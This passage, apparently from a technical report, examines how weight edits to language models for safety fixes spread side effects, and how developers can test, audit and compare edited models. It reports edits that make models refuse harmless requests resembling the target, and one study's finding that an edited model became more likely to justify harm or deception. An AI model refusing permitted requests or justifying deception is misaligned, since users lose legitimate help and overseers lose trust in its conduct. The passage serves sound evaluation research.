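*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* offers a possible explanation for why small edits spread. A layer's internal activity varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, calculated from $n$ sample inputs, the activity along that direction typically has size $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. When an edit changes it by $c_k$, the relative change is

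$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was more than 100 million times the smallest. A change too small to notice along the strongest direction could therefore far exceed the normal activity along the weakest. This matters only if later layers use the weak directions, which the mathematics does not establish. In experiments, larger relative changes were associated with worse locality under ROME and MEMIT, but not under AlphaEdit. The theory is best treated as a hypothesis, but the observed side effects are enough to raise the estimate.

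Haste probably affects safety edits about as much as software patches. A safety edit often responds to harm that users are already experiencing, so developers are under pressure to release it quickly. However, a developer can sometimes reduce the harm with a written instruction to the model while testing the edit. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, then began fully withdrawing the update on Monday.

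### Discrete faults and slight shifts

Rates of bad software patches count distinct faults that someone noticed. A weight edit shifts many outputs slightly, often without harm, so the share of bad edits depends heavily on the threshold for calling an edit bad. All five sexism edits lowered MMLU accuracy, by 0.5 to 5.4 points, so all five were bad if any measurable loss counts. The rate could be lower than in software if an edit is bad only when the developer would withdraw it.

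Even a slight shift can matter in a widely used model. If a model receives 10 million harmless requests a day and an edit raises its refusal rate on them from 1.0% to 1.1%, it will refuse 10,000 more requests a day, although there may be no single prompt that reliably reproduces the fault.

Changes close to the target can also be large. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. A repair method called CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.52 points on Gemma-3-4B, but the share of harmless neighbours that the models refused rose by 26.3 and 22.0 points, respectively.

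CAST adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights, so this is only indirect evidence about weight edits. Still, it suggests that the small size of most changes is a reason to lower the estimate for unrelated subjects, but not for harmless requests that resemble the target.

### Rates before and after testing

Many of the published rates of bad software fixes describe fixes that had already passed review and tests. The Firefox changes, for instance, had gone through unit tests, regression tests and code review. The share of bad changes must have been higher before these checks, so the published rates are probably too low for an untested model edit.

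*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined 100 fixes for neural-network code that were posted without formal review on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and found that 29% introduced a new bug. These were fixes to the code that builds and trains networks, and people posting there may take less care than a company takes over its own product.

### Withdrawal, model size and research methods

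A developer who has kept the old weights can undo an edit exactly. Withdrawing a software patch can be harder, for example if the new version has already converted customers' files to a new format. Being able to restore the old weights reduces the harm from a bad edit but doesn't make one less likely, and it helps only after someone has noticed the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing its update three days after completing the release, and the withdrawal took about 24 hours.

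Most experiments on edits use small models, and some apply thousands of edits in a row. A company that makes one carefully tested edit to a large model should see less damage, which lowers the estimate. Larger models held up better in some of the earlier experiments. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights, but their method's advantage over the alternatives did not consistently grow with model size.

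Models that reason at length before answering may be harder to edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* compared an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model, each with 8 billion weights, after a long series of edits. With the editing method AlphaEdit, the average score across four measures was 35.5 for the chat model and 24.2 for the reasoning model. An edited reasoning model could produce the right next word, then return to the old fact as it reasoned. Because many deployed models now reason this way, this raises the estimate of how often fixes will be incomplete.

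These differences are too small to justify assuming that safety edits are more reliable than software fixes. Safety edits are plausibly less reliable, mainly because of hidden dependencies, but there is little evidence for this.

### How many bad edits pass the tests

The share of bad edits that reach users depends on the tests as well as the edits. The example below uses three assumptions, none of which comes from measurements of safety edits in production:

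- **20% of edits are bad before testing.** This is near the middle of the range that Yin and colleagues found for operating systems.
- **The regression suite catches 70% of bad edits.** The 30 coding agents had 500 tasks each, or 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 did not pass the original tests. Stricter tests rejected another 2,184. If all of these were wrong, the original tests caught about 64% of the wrong attempts.
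- **The suite wrongly fails 10% of good edits.** Yu and colleagues found that their stricter tests were too specific on 10.6% of tasks and could have rejected valid fixes. They corrected those tests before reporting their main results.

Out of 1,000 edits, 200 would be bad, and 60 of those would pass. Of the 800 good edits, 720 would pass. The bad share of the 780 passing edits is therefore 60/780, or 7.7%. In general, if $b$ is the share of edits that are bad, $c$ the share of bad edits caught and $f$ the share of good edits wrongly failed, the share of passing edits that are bad is

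$$q = \frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Starting rates of 14.8% and 24.4%, the ends of the range from Yin and colleagues, give 5.5% and 9.7%.

These starting rates may be too low, because vendors had already released the fixes in that study. If software tests also catch 70% of bad fixes and wrongly fail 10% of good ones, a 20% rate of bad fixes after testing implies about 43% before. Even Capers Jones's average of 7% would imply about 18%, if it describes repairs that had passed such tests. A starting rate of 20% is therefore somewhat optimistic for an edit as unreliable as a software fix.

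The risk grows with each release. If the edits are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passing edits is bad is

$$1 - (1-q)^{10} = 1 - 0.923^{10} \approx 55\%$$

With starting rates of 14.8% and 24.4%, the chance is 43% and 64%. With 43% it is 89%.

The assumption of independence is probably false. Edits that are harmless separately can cause harm together, which makes 55% too low. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. But ten edits made with one method and checked with one suite may also share flaws that the suite misses. Bad edits would then tend to occur together, which would lower the chance of having at least one but raise the chance of having several.

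### Which improvement helps most

The table shows the effect of halving each source of error, starting from the same assumptions.

| Improvement | Bad share of passing edits | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 55% |
| Wrongly fail 5% of good edits instead of 10% | 7.3% | 53% |
| Catch 85% of bad edits instead of 70% | 4.0% | 34% |
| Make 10% of edits bad instead of 20% | 3.6% | 30% |
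| Catch 85% and make 10% bad | 1.8% | 17% |

Making fewer bad edits reduces the risk most, though only slightly more than catching more of them. Releasing five edits instead of ten has a similar effect, lowering the chance that at least one is bad from 55% to 33%. Reducing false alarms hardly changes the risk, but rejecting a good safety edit leaves the original flaw in place for longer, and 80 of the 220 edits that fail in the example are good.

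Better tests are probably the easier improvement, because a developer who can't read the weights has few ways to recognise a bad edit without testing it. Yu and colleagues strengthened their tests by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then adding tests to reject the ones that passed the existing tests. With these additions, the tests exposed a wrong patch on 251 tasks, up from 198.

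A developer could do the same with deliberately bad edits. For the drug-dose flaw, one edit might make the model refuse all questions about medicines, and another might make it refuse only when the word "child" appears. The developer could then measure the share of these edits that the suite catches and use it instead of the assumed 70%, although real mistakes may be subtler than deliberate ones.

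The suite will also catch fewer bad edits if the developer keeps adjusting a failed edit until it passes, because the adjustments can remove the failures that the tests detect and leave others in place. A separate set of tests reserved for the final decision would help prevent this.

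## Finding out what an edit can affect and what it did affect

For a simple weight edit, a developer can calculate how much the edit changes the edited matrix's output for any given prompt. This calculation does not show how the final answer will change, because later layers can amplify or cancel the effect, so the developer also has to compare what the original and edited models write. One automated comparison found many differences after ten small factual edits, although scores on a yes-or-no questionnaire had barely changed.

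### Impact analysis in software

Arnold and Bohner (1993), in *Impact Analysis*, define change-impact analysis as identifying the potential consequences of a change, or what to modify to accomplish it. The analyst lists the parts the change obviously involves and estimates which others it could affect. Afterwards, the analyst can compare this estimate with the parts programmers actually had to modify. Without good tools, people tend to guess too low. Jönsson and Lindvall mention a study from the late 1990s in which practitioners on an industrial project underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three.

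Most tools start from a dependency graph, which has an arrow wherever one part of a program relies on another. Program slicing follows these arrows from a statement to find everything that could affect it or everything it could affect. (These slices are unrelated to the slices of a regression suite.) A static method reads the code without running it and allows for every possible input, so its estimate can include much of the program. A dynamic method considers only what happens when the program runs on some tests, so its estimate is smaller but may not hold for other inputs.

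Some tools analyze a change after the programmer has made it. Chianti, a tool for Java, compares two versions of a program, breaks the edit into many small changes, and works out which tests each one could affect. Over a year of changes to the program Daikon, an average of 52% of the tests were affected, but each of those tests depended on only about 4% of the small changes. A programmer with a failed test would therefore have had few changes to inspect.

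Predicting a change's effects before making it is harder. *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis* (Cai and Santelices, 2015) gives an example with six short methods (named blocks of code), M0 to M5. M0 calls M1, which calls M2 and then M3. M2 calls M5 if its input is positive. M0 calls M4 only if M1 returns a positive number, which does not happen in the test run.

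The dynamic method assumes that a change to M2 could affect anything that runs or resumes after M2 starts, so it lists M0, M1, M2, M3 and M5. But reversing the condition in M2 alters the behaviour of only M2 and M5, so the precision is 40%. The method can also miss code that a change affects. For a change to M3, it lists M0, M1 and M3. If M3 now returns a positive number, M0 will call M4 for the first time, but the list omits M4 because M4 never ran in the original program.

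Both errors were common in real programs. Average precision was 38% to 50%, so at least half of the listed methods were unaffected. Average recall was about 50% to 56% for most kinds of change, so the lists missed nearly half of the affected methods. Recall reached 87% for a set of bug fixes that other researchers had prepared for their studies. Accuracy was lower for developers' real changes than for artificial ones.

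A dependency graph is even less useful for a language model, because nearly every prompt passes through the edited matrix. Arnold and Bohner suggested, as a rough goal, that an estimate should cover the entire system in only 5% of analyses. An estimate based on the dependency graph would do so every time a matrix was edited. A useful prediction for a model has to estimate how much the edit affects each prompt.

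### How much of a ROME edit reaches another prompt

ROME makes such a prediction possible. Like MEMIT, it edits a matrix $W$ that converts keys into values, and it takes the subject's key from the last token of the subject's name. The edit is meant to make $W$ return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

Let $\Delta$ be the change to the matrix, let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the gap between the wanted value and the present one, and let the columns of $K$ be a large sample of other keys. If the old matrix already fitted its stored values as well as it could, the problem reduces to

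$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r$$

Each row $\delta$ of $\Delta$ can be solved separately. Its contribution to the total is $\delta C\delta^{\top}$, where $C = KK^{\top}$ records how heavily the sample uses each direction. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2C\delta^{\top} = \mu k_*$$

so every row is a multiple of $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The constraint fixes the multiples, and stacking the rows gives the rank-one change that ROME makes:

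$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Multiplying by the key $k$ of some other input shows what happens to its value:

$$\Delta k = s(k)\,r, \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Every input therefore gets the same change $r$, multiplied by its own share $s(k)$. The share is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key the edit does not affect. It can also be negative or greater than 1.

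Suppose each key has only two numbers, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $k_* = (2, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1)$ and the denominator is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. For the key $(2, 0.8)$ the numerator is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.8$, so its share is 0.9. The last column shows what the shares would be without the correction for $C$.

| Key | Share of the change | Share without $C$ |
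|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |

The key $(2, -1)$ looks fairly similar to the edited key, but the edit has no effect on it. The two keys agree in the first number and disagree in the second. The first number counts for less because it varies a lot across the sample, so the two effects cancel exactly. A developer who judged risk by ordinary similarity would therefore worry about the wrong key.

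The shares in this example are large because the keys have only two numbers. If $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the sample, the typical (root-mean-square) share across that sample is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}}$$

The quantity under the root averages $d$ for keys with $d$ numbers. With 10,000 numbers per key, an edit to an ordinary key would typically give each other key about 1% of the change, but a few closely related keys could each still get nearly all of it.

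Other questions about the same subject are the clearest example. In a GPT model, each token draws information only from the tokens before it. The prompts "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore have identical keys at the end of the name and get the same change there. This helps explain why, in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the new answer often appeared in response to questions about a different fact about the same subject. ROME's method for choosing $v_*$ is designed to limit the problem by penalising changes to how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a". This protects the model's general description of the subject, but not necessarily specific facts such as the architect's name.

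The calculation takes little compute. A developer can run each prompt through the old model once, record the keys, and rank the prompts by share to decide which to test first.

### Why the share does not predict the answer

To predict whether an edit will change the top answer to a prompt, a developer needs to know how confident the old model was, as well as the prompt's share. Suppose that later layers passed on every change in proportion, and that the full edit shifted the log-odds by 6 from the old answer toward the new one. For a prompt with a share of 0.5, the log-odds would shift by 3. If the old model gave its answer a probability of 99%, the edited model would still give it 83%. For a prompt with a share of 0.1, the log-odds would shift by only 0.6. But if the old model preferred its answer by just 60% to 40%, that answer's probability would fall to 45% and the top answer would change.

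In real layers, the change in output is not proportional to the change in input. The layers rescale their inputs, some neurons respond only above a threshold, and attention may copy most of a value or almost none of it. Hakimi and colleagues' method for suppressing memorised text had the same limit. They could calculate what fraction of a requested change to a word's direct score an edit would achieve. But the final prediction also depended on neuron activity, normalisation and later computation, so they had to measure side effects by experiment.

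It is even harder to work out what an edit to several layers can affect, because changing one layer's output may make the keys in later layers differ from those the developer recorded. Low-rank fine-tuning changes the first edited matrix's output by $BAk$, which is easy to calculate, but the update may alter matrices in dozens of layers. It is then simpler to run the original and edited models and compare their answers. The same is true of the drug-dose edit, which does not target a single fact.

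### What null-space editing guarantees

AlphaEdit is meant to guarantee that some inputs get no change at all. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of knowledge they want to preserve in a matrix $K_0$. They find the directions that these keys do not use, called the null space, and build a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from the edit. In exact arithmetic $PK_0 = 0$, so

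$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The edited matrix then returns the old value for every preserved key, however large the edit is. If all the keys in a prompt were preserved, later layers would receive exactly the same input as before and the answer could not change. This guarantee would not require predicting what later layers do.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that $K_0K_0^{\top}$ typically has no zero eigenvalues. The preserved keys then leave no direction completely unused, and only a zero edit satisfies the guarantee exactly. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, but each edit then slightly changes the preserved values. In tests on LLaMA3-8B, these changes grew over 2,000 edits and were often larger than those from MEMIT, which makes no such guarantee.

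Protecting one direction can push the change into another, as the two-number example shows. Its matrix $C$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so neither direction is unused. Suppose a developer sets an unrealistically high cut-off of 2 and therefore treats the second direction as unused. If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the key $(0, 1)$ now gets the full change instead of half of it. The key $(2, -1)$, which ROME's edit did not affect, gets the full change in reverse, a share of −1.

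The preserved keys are also only a sample, usually from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. In Fang and colleagues' own tests, the score for questions about similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3. This was a large drop, although every other method they tested scored lower. Wikipedia facts are also unlikely to include many examples of a model declining a request. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original scores but found that large numbers of edits degraded refusal behaviour, which the original tests did not cover. They also note that the guarantee depends on the editor identifying the right key for the subject.

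The null-space projection may not be the main reason AlphaEdit works. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's default projection $P$ is almost the identity matrix, so it removes almost nothing, because only a few dozen directions exceeded the cut-off. Switching the projection off hardly affected the results over the normal range of settings, but weakening the penalty on large changes made performance collapse.

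Lowering the cut-off to protect more directions improved locality, but the edits succeeded much less often. The likely reason, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), is that the projection also removes part of the edit when the edited key uses the same directions as existing knowledge. AlphaEdit is therefore better treated as a way to limit the size of edits than as proof that an edit left something unchanged.

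### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

A developer might try to limit side effects by finding where the model stores a behaviour and editing only there. The usual tool is causal tracing, in which Meng and colleagues garbled a subject's name and then restored internal values one at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, garbling the name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single internal state in layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 points. This seems to suggest editing layer 15.

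Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used ROME and other methods to edit facts at different layers, then checked whether edits worked better where causal tracing had located the fact. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing the layer. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored.

Tracing finds places where information about the right answer passes through the model, but an edit can work anywhere that a new signal can override the old one, and there may be many such places. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

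The finding concerns facts, and behaviours such as refusal may work differently. Still, a reviewer should give little weight to the argument that an edit is safe because it changes only the layer where the model "stores" the flaw. Developers would do better to choose the layer by comparing edits at several layers.

### Comparing what the two models write

Tests written in advance can find only the changes that someone thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to look for other changes and a statistical test to discard those that could be due to chance. Their procedure has six steps:

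1. Collect a large bank of prompts and sort it into contexts, which are groups of prompts on a similar subject.
2. Give the prompts to the old and new models with the same settings, and divide each context's prompts into two sets.
3. Show a strong language model about 20 replies from each model, all from one set, and ask it to describe how they differ. This description is a hypothesis.
4. Show a cheaper model the hypothesis and a single reply from the other set, without revealing which model wrote it. The cheaper model, acting as a judge, rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the old model. Repeat this for many replies.
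5. Test whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance, and keep only the hypotheses that pass.
6. Ask the strong model to group the remaining hypotheses into themes.

The measure in the fifth step is the AUC, the probability that a random reply from the old model gets a higher rating than a random reply from the new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Testing 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce several false positives, so Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $i$ for which

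$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,\frac{i}{M}$$

They keep the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values, so on average no more than about 5% of those kept should be false.

A hypothesis that passes may still be wrong in some details, because it may combine several differences and the judge may have relied on only one.

### The recovery tests

Pope and colleagues tested whether the procedure finds real differences by giving a Gemini model a hidden instruction to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or someone interested in music. They then compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this comparison four times for each of 36 personas, each time using 35 contexts about subjects other than the persona.

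On average, 34.6 of the 35 contexts produced a hypothesis that passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. A separate model then judged whether each of these hypotheses described the hidden persona. At least one did in every run, and on average 65% of the contexts revealed it. On a sample of hypotheses, the model agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, while the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

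Some personas were much harder to find. An instruction to be interested in influencing the world showed up in 88% of contexts, but an instruction to oppose LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10%, probably because the model tended not to follow it.

These tests are good evidence that the procedure can find and describe a strong, general change. They are weaker evidence that it works on weight edits, because a persona affects nearly every reply and a small edit may affect only a few.

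### Results for edited and unlearned models

Pope and colleagues then made ten successive ROME edits to Llama3-8B. One edit changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's last city of residence to Tirana, Albania. On average, the edited model scored 98.3% on the new facts and rewordings of them.

They also examined a Llama2-7B model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and a Llama3.1-8B model trained on another model's reasoning. The prompts came from three banks: statements that might reveal a persona, the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

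| Change to the model | Persona statements (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The 41 hypotheses are notable because a conventional test on the same persona statements found almost no change. The test asks a model whether it agrees with a statement and measures the probability that it answers "yes". The edits shifted that probability by only about 0.015 on average. The edited model agreed with much the same statements but wrote differently about them.

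Many of the differences fell into three themes. The edited model often treated a prompt as a psychological assessment, with rating scales and diagnostic labels. It also drifted into unrelated politics, especially about Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and when completing sentences about entertainers, it tended to describe them as political figures. Finally, it was more likely to justify harm or deception. The political drift probably came from the edits, since Tirana was one of the new answers. Pope and colleagues suspect that the assessment style came from the question format of the editing data.

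The result for the unlearned model depended on the prompts. When the prompts were persona statements, none of the 135 hypotheses passed, which suggests that unlearning had little effect on the model's apparent values. But when the prompts were sentence openings, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or wrote something vague. Testing with persona statements alone would have missed this effect, which was mild, with no AUC above 0.644.

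### How much weight these results can bear

The number of hypotheses that pass is a poor measure of how much damage an edit did, because several hypotheses can describe the same change. The number also depends on how many ratings each hypothesis gets, since more ratings make smaller differences detectable. Pope and colleagues used 120 ratings per hypothesis for the reasoning model, 200 for the ROME edits and 400 for unlearning. This may partly explain why the ROME edits produced more passing hypotheses on sentence openings than the much broader training on reasoning did.

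The count also varies between runs and judges. The count of 41 has a standard deviation of 12 across the three runs. For the ROME edits, about 29 hypotheses per bank passed with the main judge, averaged over the three banks, compared with 14 and 17 with two other judges. But all three judges ranked the three interventions in the same order. A sensible control would be a copy of the model with random weight changes of the same size, which Anand used when studying how edits affect a model's use of documents. Running the procedure on this copy would show how many of the differences are specific to the edit.

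Rare failures are the biggest gap. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the new model's replies in a context are unmistakably different and the rest are indistinguishable from the old model's. The AUC is then

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

According to Pope and colleagues' planning formula, 400 ratings give an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of about 0.62 under a strict correction for 135 hypotheses. An AUC of that size corresponds to a change in roughly a quarter of the replies. If an edit made one reply in 100 dangerous, the AUC would be 0.505, and detecting it with the same reliability would take more than 200,000 ratings. The model that writes the hypothesis would probably miss the problem too, because a sample of 20 replies has only an 18% chance of containing a dangerous one.

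The procedure is therefore best for finding broad, unexpected changes, and dangerous but rare replies need targeted tests. It is cheap enough to use on every edit. Pope and colleagues paid about 10 cents per hypothesis for the ROME comparison, or roughly $20 for all 200, not counting the cost of generating the replies. For the drug-dose edit, the developer should add contexts close to the target, such as adult doses, poisoning emergencies and unit conversions, as well as messages from worried parents about other subjects.

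### Comparing the models' internals

A developer or auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to see which matrices changed. For a ROME edit, the difference also contains information about the edited subject. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer. Every row of the difference is a multiple of $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, so multiplying that vector by $C$ gives the direction of the edited key. An auditor could compare this direction with the keys of many names to check whether the vendor edited the subject it claimed to. The method would not work for a broad fine-tuning update, which has no single key.

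Comparing internal activity is more useful for studying behaviour. The developer gives both models the same prompts, records the activity in each layer, and subtracts one set of recordings from the other. To interpret the difference, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a medical subject or an upcoming refusal.

Finding out what an edit affected is easiest when the developer already knows what to look for, such as the harmful persona identified in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* or the lingering preference for an old fact that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured. In the drug-dose case, the developer could check whether a known pattern like these becomes more active in conversations unrelated to medicine after the edit.

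Finding unknown features is harder. One approach is to train a small network (a crosscoder) to describe the activity of the original and edited models with a single list of features. If only one model uses a feature, the edit may have added or removed it. However, the training rewards short descriptions, which can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both use it. A small edit may also activate existing features in the wrong places without creating new ones.

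Similar overall activity before and after an edit is weak evidence that the model's answers are unchanged. Fang and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit preserved the overall distribution of LLaMA3's internal activity, yet the model's score on questions about similar subjects fell by more than 21 points. Reading the original and edited models' replies to the prompts whose activity changed most is more informative.

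## Choosing which tests to rerun after an edit

An engineer who changes one part of a program can often show that most of the stored tests will give the same results as before, and skip them. This is rarely possible with an ordinary language model, because every prompt passes through the edited weights. A developer should therefore rerun every test that a computer can grade quickly, and be selective only about tests that need hours of computing or a person to read the replies.

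### Safe selection in software

Regression test selection means choosing which stored tests to rerun after a change instead of rerunning all of them. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) calls a method safe if it selects every stored test that can reveal a fault in the changed program. No algorithm can identify exactly those tests in every case, but an algorithm can select a larger group that is certain to include them by choosing every test that runs code the change added, altered or removed.

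One method starts with a record of the route each test took through the old program. It maps all the possible routes through the old and new programs, then compares the two maps step by step from the beginning. Wherever corresponding steps differ, it selects every test that reached that point in the old program.

One example is a short program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1 (which triggers an error message), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer deletes a line that handles valid numbers, the algorithm selects only the test with 1, 2 and 3. If the programmer adds a line to the error branch, the algorithm selects only the test with −1. But if the programmer adds a check near the start, it selects all three, because every test runs that check.

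The guarantee depends on controlled regression testing, Rothermel and Harrold's term for running the new program under the same conditions as the old one. They also assume that the old program passed every test and that no test is out of date. Selection is worthwhile only if the analysis takes less time than running the tests it leaves out.

### Savings from selection by file, class and method

Many tools track larger units than single steps. Ekstazi, for example, records which files each test depends on and reruns the test only if one of them has changed. In *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*, Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) tested a version of Ekstazi for Microsoft's .NET platform. The .NET version reduced testing time by 43.7% on average for open-source projects and by 65.3% for a Microsoft project that already had a simpler way of skipping tests.

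Some changes to a file have no effect on what the program does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took account of this and selected 41.7% fewer tests than Ekstazi across 1,150 versions of 23 projects, with no loss of safety.

Tracking smaller units can save much more. Lou, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Regression Test Selection Affect Program Repair?*, studied 12 programs that repair Java code automatically. Such a program generates a possible patch, runs the tests until one fails, and then tries another patch. The 12 programs generated more than 2.5 million patches for 395 real bugs. On bugs in Google's Closure compiler, one of them, SimFix, ran the following number of tests per bug:

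| Unit of selection | Average number of tests run |
|---|---|
| No selection | 4,240 |
| Class (a large block of Java code) | 2,330 |
| Method (a smaller block within a class) | 450 |
| Statement | 166 |

In most other cases, selecting by method did almost as well as selecting by statement.

Savings averaged over all patches were smaller. Selecting tests by class avoided between 5% and 67% of test runs, depending on the repair program. Many patches failed their first test, which left no tests to skip. For patches that passed every test, selecting tests by statement avoided at least 97.9% of the runs. Even so, 30 of the 37 repair programs that Lou and colleagues reviewed did not use test selection.

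### Learned selection at Facebook and Google

In a very large codebase, even the tests that depend on a change can be too many to run. Facebook therefore trained a model on past code changes and their test results to predict which tests a new change might fail. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* reports that the system caught more than 99.9% of regressions before they reached other engineers, while running only a third of the tests that depended on the changed code.

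The system accepts a small, measured rate of missed faults instead of guaranteeing safe selection. Its target for catching individual test failures was just over 95%, lower than its target for catching faulty changes. The two targets are compatible because a faulty change often fails several tests, and any one failure is enough to expose it.

*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* describes a scheduler that uses machine learning to decide which tests to run early, after engineers have submitted their code, so that Google finds new faults sooner. In *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google*, Leong, Singh and colleagues (2019) built a simulator to compare selection methods on real test records.

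At Google, 84% of changes in a test's result came from flaky tests, which can pass or fail without any relevant change to the code. A method that favours tests with recent failures will therefore tend to pick flaky ones. Tests of language models can be flaky too, because a model that samples its words may pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### Why safe selection selects every test for a dense model

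Let $\Delta$ be the parts of a system that a change alters and $C(t)$ the parts that test $t$ uses. From a suite $T$, safe selection takes

$$T' = \{\, t \in T : C(t) \cap \Delta \neq \varnothing \,\}$$

A dense model uses all its matrices for every token, so an edited matrix belongs to $C(t)$ for every test $t$, and every test is selected ($T' = T$). Editing a matrix is therefore like editing the check near the start of Rothermel and Harrold's program. Tracking units smaller than a matrix doesn't help much, because even a single weight usually contributes to the calculation for every prompt.

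Controlled testing is also harder. A developer can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next token. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, small rounding differences can still change which one it chooses. These differences can arise, for instance, from processing a prompt alongside different requests.

A developer can instead accept a small risk, as Facebook does, and skip the tests that an edit is unlikely to affect. But Facebook had a large record of past changes to learn from, while a developer making its tenth edit has only nine earlier edits. Closeness is also a less reliable guide to which tests to skip than it is in software. The tests that failed at Google were generally close to the code they tested, but Zhang and colleagues found that editing one fact in a model could damage even distantly connected facts.

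### Experts and adapters that only some inputs reach

A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in some of its layers, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If an edit changes one expert and leaves the router alone, the developer can record which experts each test uses and skip the tests that don't use the edited one. Under controlled conditions this is safe, because the edit doesn't change any of the calculations in those tests.

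It may not skip many tests, however. Suppose that the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and uses them all equally often. If its choices were independent, the chance that a conversation of $n$ tokens would avoid the edited expert is

$$\left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^{n}$$

If each token independently has a 1 in 32 chance of being routed to the edited expert, the chance that a test never uses that expert is 53% for 20 tokens, 4% for 100 tokens, and about one in eight million for 500 tokens. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, so the developer might be able to skip more tests if the edited expert specialises in something unusual.

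A separate adapter is more promising. The developer can keep a low-rank update apart from the original weights and apply it only when a classifier flags a conversation as being about medicines for children. Tests that never trigger the classifier run on the original weights, so the developer can skip them.

The disadvantage is that the fix now depends on the classifier. If it misses a misspelt question from a parent, the original flaw remains. GRACE, which also applies its corrections only to matching inputs, missed most reworded questions in the tests described earlier. Whenever the classifier changes, the developer also has to rerun it on the whole suite, although this takes much less compute than generating new replies.

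### When selection is worth the trouble

Suppose a suite has 20,000 prompts and the replies average 500 tokens. The edited model would write 10 million tokens, costing $100 at $10 per million. A second model could grade the replies for a similar amount. But a pharmacist who took two minutes to read each reply would need about 670 hours. The developer should therefore run all 20,000 prompts but give the pharmacist only a selection of the replies to read.

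Selecting tests also makes sense for tasks that take an AI agent hours, and for prompts that need many attempts because the failure is rare.

Another good use is screening. A developer may try 30 versions of an edit with different training examples or settings. The repair tools in Lou and colleagues' study first ran the tests that the original program had failed, since a patch that doesn't fix the bug is not worth testing further. The developer can likewise discard any version that still shows the target flaw, then run the full suite on the rest. Because one bad reply from a language model may be chance, the developer should discard versions based on their failure rate across a group of prompts.

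### A workable order

When a developer can't run or read everything, the following order is reasonable:

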